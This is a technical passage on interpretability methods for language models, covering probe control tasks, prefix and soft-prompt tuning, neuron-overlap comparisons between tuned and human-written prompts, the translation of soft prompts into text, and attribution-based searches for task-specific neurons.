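Another way to measure what a trained component learns is to keep the pretrained model and change the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed this for probes. In its control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a preposition. No language model has learned these tags in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy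 on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags was almost the same for both probes, so it doesn't show that the second could have memorised nearly everything. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% but barely lowered it on the real ones.

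*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give a word like "love" only one tag, although it can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best solution is then to memorise a list, which is unlike ordinary language processing. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the model's vectors. This takes account of how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy.

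The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's vectors really encode the property. But for trained prompts, a control task and a random network can lead to opposite conclusions.

### A prefix that learned random tags

Li and colleagues, who compared a trained prefix with probes on GPT-2, used both controls. With random weights, the prefix did no better than always guessing the most common label on three of their five language tasks, and less than a point better on the other two. The probes learned more than the prefix from the same random weights on four of the five. With the pretrained GPT-2, the prefix beat both probes on every task. It scored 93.8% at labelling names as people, organisations and so on, compared with 88.4% for the better probe. These results are good evidence that a prefix mostly draws on what the model learned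 in pretraining.

They then gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network and method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Pretrained, neural-network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Pretrained, linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random, prefix | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random, neural-network probe | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
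| Random, linear probe | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

The prefix had the lowest selectivity of any method on the pretrained network. It learned about three quarters of the control task's arbitrary tags, which GPT-2 can't have learned in pretraining, but almost none of them in the random network. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe. The prefix presumably needs a network that can already distinguish one word from another in order to apply arbitrary tags.

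This weakens the argument from random networks. A prefix's failure on a random network shows that it needs a pretrained model to do the task, but not that the model learned the task during pretraining. With the random tags, for example, the model clearly supplied word recognition and the prefix supplied the rule.

This doesn't apply directly to skill neurons, for two reasons. First, the prefix had about 3.7 million trainable numbers (keys and values for 200 positions in each of 12 layers), 38 times as many as the soft prompt used with RoBERTa. A prompt confined to the input would probably memorise far fewer tags. Second, thousands of random tags are much harder to learn than a few dozen words that tend to appear in bad reviews, so a small prompt that couldn't learn the tags might still learn the words.

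#### Do the parts found with a prefix matter without it?

Li and colleagues also trained the prefix while removing a third of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, to see which heads each task needed. The heads kept for part-of-speech tagging were in higher layers, on average, than those kept for the other four tasks. But part-of-speech information appeared in the lowest layers with a neural-network probe. So for the same model and tasks, the layers that seemed to matter depended on the method. Claims about which layers contain skill neurons may likewise depend partly on the use of prompts.

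They also checked whether these heads matter for ordinary text with no prefix. Removing the 96 heads needed for labelling names raised GPT-2's loss in predicting Wikipedia text by 4.22, compared with 3.52 for 96 random heads. Removing the heads needed for the other tasks raised it by between 3.62 and 3.97. So heads found with a prefix do seem to matter for ordinary text too. But GPT-2's original loss was only 3.42, and removing two thirds of its heads badly damages the model whichever heads are chosen, so the differences are hard to interpret.

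### Which skill-neuron results hold up

The results with random prompts are the most reliable. They show that single neurons in pretrained RoBERTa contain a good deal of information about topic and sentiment, and some about QNLI, before prompt tuning. On SST-2, tuning then adds 13.5 points to the best neuron's score. This gain could come from better access to information already in the model, from tuning the prompt to pick out certain words, or from both.

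MNLI is harder to judge because its score depends almost entirely on tuning. Pretraining is probably necessary, since trained prompts achieved so little in random language models. But the results with random tags show that a need for pretraining isn't enough to establish whether tuning reveals an ability or adds one. On Tweet, even the tuned score is too low to support much of a claim about individual neurons.

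The noise experiments still show that the model with its prompt relies on these neurons, whatever the prompt has added. One of them also supports the view that the neurons took on their role in pretraining. Neurons found with prompts for film reviews mattered for classifying tweets with a different prompt, which would be surprising if they only reflected the prompt used to find them. Words that express sentiment in both datasets could explain part of this result.

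A control task would test the objection more directly, but it has to include any shortcut the prompt could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design one. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

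With film reviews, the control should account for individual words. A researcher could randomly assign every word in the vocabulary to group A or group B, label each review by the group with more words in it, and tune a prompt on those labels. Pretraining can't have prepared any neuron for this division. If the best neuron predicted these labels 85% of the time, a score of 91.6% on real sentiment would be little evidence of what RoBERTa had learned before tuning. If it predicted them only 55% of the time, the objection that tuning added the ability would be much weaker. Wang and colleagues report no control of this kind.

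## Whether tuned prompts and ordinary text activate the same neurons

People normally give language models ordinary text rather than soft prompts. Even if a model's skill neurons formed during pretraining, the model may use different neurons when it gets the task in ordinary words. Neurons found with a tuned prompt help explain the model's ordinary behaviour only if the model also uses them with ordinary prompts. Otherwise, the search has found a way of doing the task that the model never uses outside the experiment, and disabling those neurons might not remove the ability when the model is asked in plain English.

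### Three kinds of prompt for the same facts

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared how two left-to-right models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, respond to three kinds of prompt for factual relations, such as which continent a place belongs to. The human prompts were sentences like "X belongs to the continent of Y", where X is the place and Y the answer. The AutoPrompt prompts were strings of vocabulary tokens found by that method, such as "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y" for the same relation. The soft prompts consisted of five tuned vectors, made with the method of Zhong and colleagues.

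For each relation, they produced ten optimised prompts of each kind from different seeds, and discarded every prompt with accuracy of 10% or less. This left 21 relations for the smaller model and 24 for the larger one. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | OPT-350m | OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| Optimised words | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Optimised vectors | 54.9 | 58.0 |

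Some of the tuned vectors' advantage over text prompts probably comes from regularities in the training facts, as in the earlier experiments with BERT. The question here is whether the models use the same neurons to answer both kinds of prompt.

To measure this, the researchers inserted every subject of a relation into a prompt and counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects. If A and B are the sets of active neurons for two prompts, their overlap is

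overlap(A, B) = 100 × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a human-written prompt activates 1,000 neurons, a tuned prompt activates 800, and 300 are active under both. Together they activate 1,500 different neurons, so the overlap is 300 out of 1,500, or 20%.

Prompts of the same kind had average overlaps between 33 and 66, while prompts of different kinds averaged only 13 to 26, even though both prompts in each pair were for the same relation. The contrast was clearest between human prompts and tuned vectors.

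These numbers are hard to interpret without a chance level, which Kervadec and colleagues don't give. If each prompt activated a share s of all neurons at random, the expected overlap would be about 100 × s/(2 − s), which is 14 when a quarter of the neurons are active and 25 when 40% are. So the overlap between a human prompt and a tuned one could be well above chance or no better than chance, depending on how many neurons a typical prompt activates.

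In OPT-350m, pairs of human prompts that shared more active neurons also gave the same answer more often, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.54 for pairs of tuned prompts, but −0.04 when one prompt was human and the other tuned. This may be because overlap varied less among the mixed pairs, which would weaken any correlation. Still, similar answers are not enough to show that a tuned prompt and a human prompt activate the same neurons.

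The researchers also trained linear classifiers to tell from one layer's activations which of two kinds of prompt the model had received. They tested each classifier on relations it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising the subject matter. Accuracy was typically very high in every layer, compared with 50% for guessing, and the easiest comparisons involved tuned vectors. But in OPT-350m, on average 99.5% of a classifier's weights were zero, so it used only about 20 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A few neurons are therefore enough to identify the kind of prompt, even if most of the others respond similarly to both kinds.

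### Neurons for words and neurons for code

Kervadec and colleagues then looked for neurons typical of each kind of prompt. They counted a neuron as typical of one kind if it was among the 20% that this kind activated most often and the 20% that the other two kinds activated least often. The neuron also had to have a large gradient, meaning that the model's top prediction was sensitive to it. In OPT-350m, 14 neurons were typical of human prompts, 4 of optimised words and 58 of tuned vectors.

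The researchers next ran Wikipedia text through the model and listed the tokens that activated these neurons most strongly. The list for neurons associated with human prompts included "why", "noticed" and "really". The list for those associated with tuned vectors consisted of punctuation, strings of unusual characters and fragments of code such as "println". The researchers tentatively suggest that only natural-language prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit.

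The selection rule doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it excludes every neuron that human and tuned prompts both activate often. Any language neurons they share would therefore not appear in the lists. The rule leaves 14 neurons out of about 98,000, and only 6 in OPT-1.3b. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that the word lists are also noisy, because rare tokens such as "magikarp" can activate a neuron strongly. They also don't know how neurons that respond to code help the model name the right continent.

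The overlap in activated neurons between different kinds of prompt tended to be higher in OPT-1.3b than in OPT-350m, so the gap may narrow with size. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the overlap expected by chance may differ between them. If the trend is real, it would matter a good deal, since current models are far larger than either.

The study's biggest limitation for understanding skill neurons is that it compares *active* neurons. A neuron can be active under both prompts but predict the label under only one. In the example above, the 300 shared neurons might include all the neurons whose activation separates right answers from wrong ones, or none of them. The accuracies also differ by a factor of almost two, so some of the difference in activity may come from whether the model succeeds at the task. Comparing prompts with equal accuracy would help rule this out.

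### A tuned prompt's nearest words can mislead

If a tuned prompt could be read as words, one could easily test whether those words activate the same neurons by giving them to the model in place of the prompt. The obvious way to read the prompt is to replace each of its vectors with the vocabulary word whose embedding has the highest dot product with that vector.

However, many different vectors have the same nearest word. In a toy vocabulary where "good" is (2, 0) and "table" is (0, 2), the vector (3, 1) has a dot product of 6 with "good" and 2 with "table", so its nearest word is "good". The vector (300, 299) also has "good" as its nearest word, with dot products of 600 and 598, but it would affect the model very differently.

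Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how far this can go. They picked a text with no relation to the task and tuned a prompt to do the task while staying close to that text. For a text of *l* tokens with embeddings e₁ to eₗ, they minimised

L′ = L + γ · (1/l) Σₖ ‖pₖ − eₖ‖²

where L is the usual loss, p₁ to pₗ are the prompt vectors and γ, usually 0.01, sets the penalty for moving away from the text. The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. There were 62 texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences.

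On SST-2, prompts restricted to stay close to a chosen text averaged 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for unrestricted prompts of the same length, and their nearest words matched the chosen text with an F1 score of 98.1%. On four of the five datasets, the F1 score was at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was 2% or less. One prompt for sorting news by topic scored 89.2% even though it reads exactly like an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and a prompt for five-way sentiment classification reads as a line of C++ code.

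Keeping the tuned prompt near a text lowered accuracy by about 1.5% on average, whether the text described the task correctly or was irrelevant. With irrelevant texts, the drop was smaller in larger models, at 0.2% for the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% for the smallest. Very short texts were harder to match, and with only four tokens the F1 score stayed below 60%.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that each word has a region of vectors around it that read as that word, and that a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in behaviour. So even a narrow region contains prompts for many tasks.

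The researchers started each prompt at the chosen text and penalised distance from it, so the experiment shows that such prompts exist, not that ordinary tuning produces them. The words nearest a tuned prompt can still contain clues to its task, such as the "science" and "technology" that Lester and colleagues found near their prompt vectors. Clues appeared even in this experiment when the prompt matched the chosen text slightly less closely. In a random sentence that ended in "passive sheep", tuning for film sentiment changed "passive" to "terrible", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. But the nearest words can't confirm what a prompt does, even when they make sense, and nonsense isn't evidence that the prompt's neurons are unrelated to language.

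### Translating soft prompts into language

More recent methods use a language model to interpret soft prompts. InSPEcT (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) takes the activations that a soft prompt produces at one layer and inserts them at another layer of the same model while it processes a text that asks for a task description. The model then generates the description. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that most pairs of layers produce nonsense, and that finding a good pair in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct means searching 1,024 of them.

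Kongsomjit and colleagues tuned a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each of thousands of tasks, paired each prompt with a text about its task, and trained a copy of the same Llama model to translate the vectors into the text. They trained one version on 5,500 synthetic classification datasets, with the five class names as the text, and the other on 539 tasks that were more varied and had written instructions.

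On new classification prompts, the first translator identified 80% of the correct classes, while InSPEcT identified none. For a prompt tuned to tell medicines apart, the translator correctly listed "antiviral", "antibiotic", "analgesic" and "antifungal", but it missed "antipyretic" and wrongly added "antiseptic". The two methods tied on three of the five datasets used in earlier work on InSPEcT, and the translator did better on the other two. On TREC, a question-classification task, it identified 83% of the classes, compared with 16% for InSPEcT.

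The test with the varied tasks was harder. For each task, Kongsomjit and colleagues wrote ten translations of the soft prompt and kept the one that worked best on the training examples. They gave this text to the model as an ordinary prompt, without the soft prompt, and compared the model's outputs with the correct ones using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1. The translations scored 0.22 on average, about 32% of the soft prompts' 0.7. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13% of the soft prompts' score.

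The translator doesn't explain the whole gap, because the original written instructions did only somewhat better on the held-out tasks and scored about 0.2 on the training tasks. Even a correct description of the task therefore leaves out most of what made the soft prompt successful. The rest could include the expected answer format and regularities in the 450 training examples per task, though the paper doesn't separate these.

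In a second 2026 study, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a vision-language model described its own soft prompt. The model was given each training image along with the soft prompt and described the objects it was detecting. These descriptions were then condensed into one instruction. The instruction matched the performance of DetPO, a program that searches for good prompts in words. DetPO scored 12.5 on object detection, and the soft prompts scored 14.2. The model had the images as input while writing, so part of the description may have come from them rather than from the soft prompt.

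So far, these translations have been of limited use for studying neurons. A researcher who tuned a prompt on film reviews already knows that the task is sentiment. Learning *how* the prompt works, for example whether it relies on a few negative words, would be more useful. Kongsomjit and colleagues say that their translator can't provide this information because its training texts only describe what each task is.

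### Finding task neurons without a soft prompt

Researchers can also look for task-specific neurons without a soft prompt. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the feed-forward neurons behind 46 tasks in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and code. Nine tested physical reasoning, and nine tested social reasoning.

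Every input is ordinary text and comes with a slightly altered version that has a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The score for neuron *i* is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · gᵢ

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are its activations on the two versions and gᵢ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to that neuron. With activations of 0.9 and 0.4 and a gradient of 2, the score is 1. If the activations are 0.101 and 0.100, it is only 0.002. Predictivity could give both neurons a perfect score.

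Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Two random sets this small would overlap by about 0.05%, so these percentages aren't comparable with those of Kervadec and colleagues, who counted every active neuron.

To test whether the models rely on these neurons, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced their activations with values from the altered version of the input. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

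| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This avoids the main problem with setting neurons to zero, but if a neuron's activation barely changes between two versions of a physics question, replacing it will do little damage there even if the model needs that neuron. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average, which makes that explanation less likely.

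Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons could be responding to subject matter. The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 as a control, because it can't solve the reasoning tasks, and found only a broad division between language and everything else. That suggests the finer divisions in the larger models depend on solving the problems, although GPT-2 probably also represents word meanings less well.

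### What a tuned prompt still offers

The case for soft prompts is weaker for a model that follows written instructions than it was for RoBERTa in 2022. Han and colleagues' method finds neurons using ordinary text, accounts for their effect on the output, and works in models a thousand times the size of RoBERTa-base. But it needs a model that can already do the task. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, and at least 60% of the pairs in each task had to meet that standard.

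Comparing activations on ordinary text also requires pairs of inputs that differ in little besides the feature being studied. These are easy to make for sums, where changing one number is enough, but it is hard to turn a long favourable film review into an unfavourable one with few other changes. A soft prompt needs only labelled examples, and it can get a usable answer from a small model or on a task that is hard to describe in words. It also provides fixed positions at which to compare activations. However, its trained vectors may make the model process the task differently from how it would with ordinary text.

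Neither Kervadec and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues settle whether tuned prompts and ordinary text activate the same skill neurons. Wang and colleagues report no comparison of the neuron rankings from hand-written and tuned prompts. Their adapter and BitFit results can't substitute for that comparison, because those models were also trained on the task.

A direct comparison would use one instruction-following model and one labelled dataset of reviews. The researcher would add either a written instruction or a tuned prompt after each review, record activations at the last position before the answer, and rank the neurons by predictivity for each kind of prompt. Comparing two tuned prompts trained from different seeds, and two differently worded instructions, would show how much agreement to expect between prompts of the same kind.

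The more important step would be to disrupt the neurons found with the tuned prompt while the model follows the written instruction. If accuracy fell about as much as it does when the researcher disrupts the neurons ranked highest for the written instruction, the tuned prompt would have led the researcher to neurons that the model uses for ordinary text, even if the two rankings differed.
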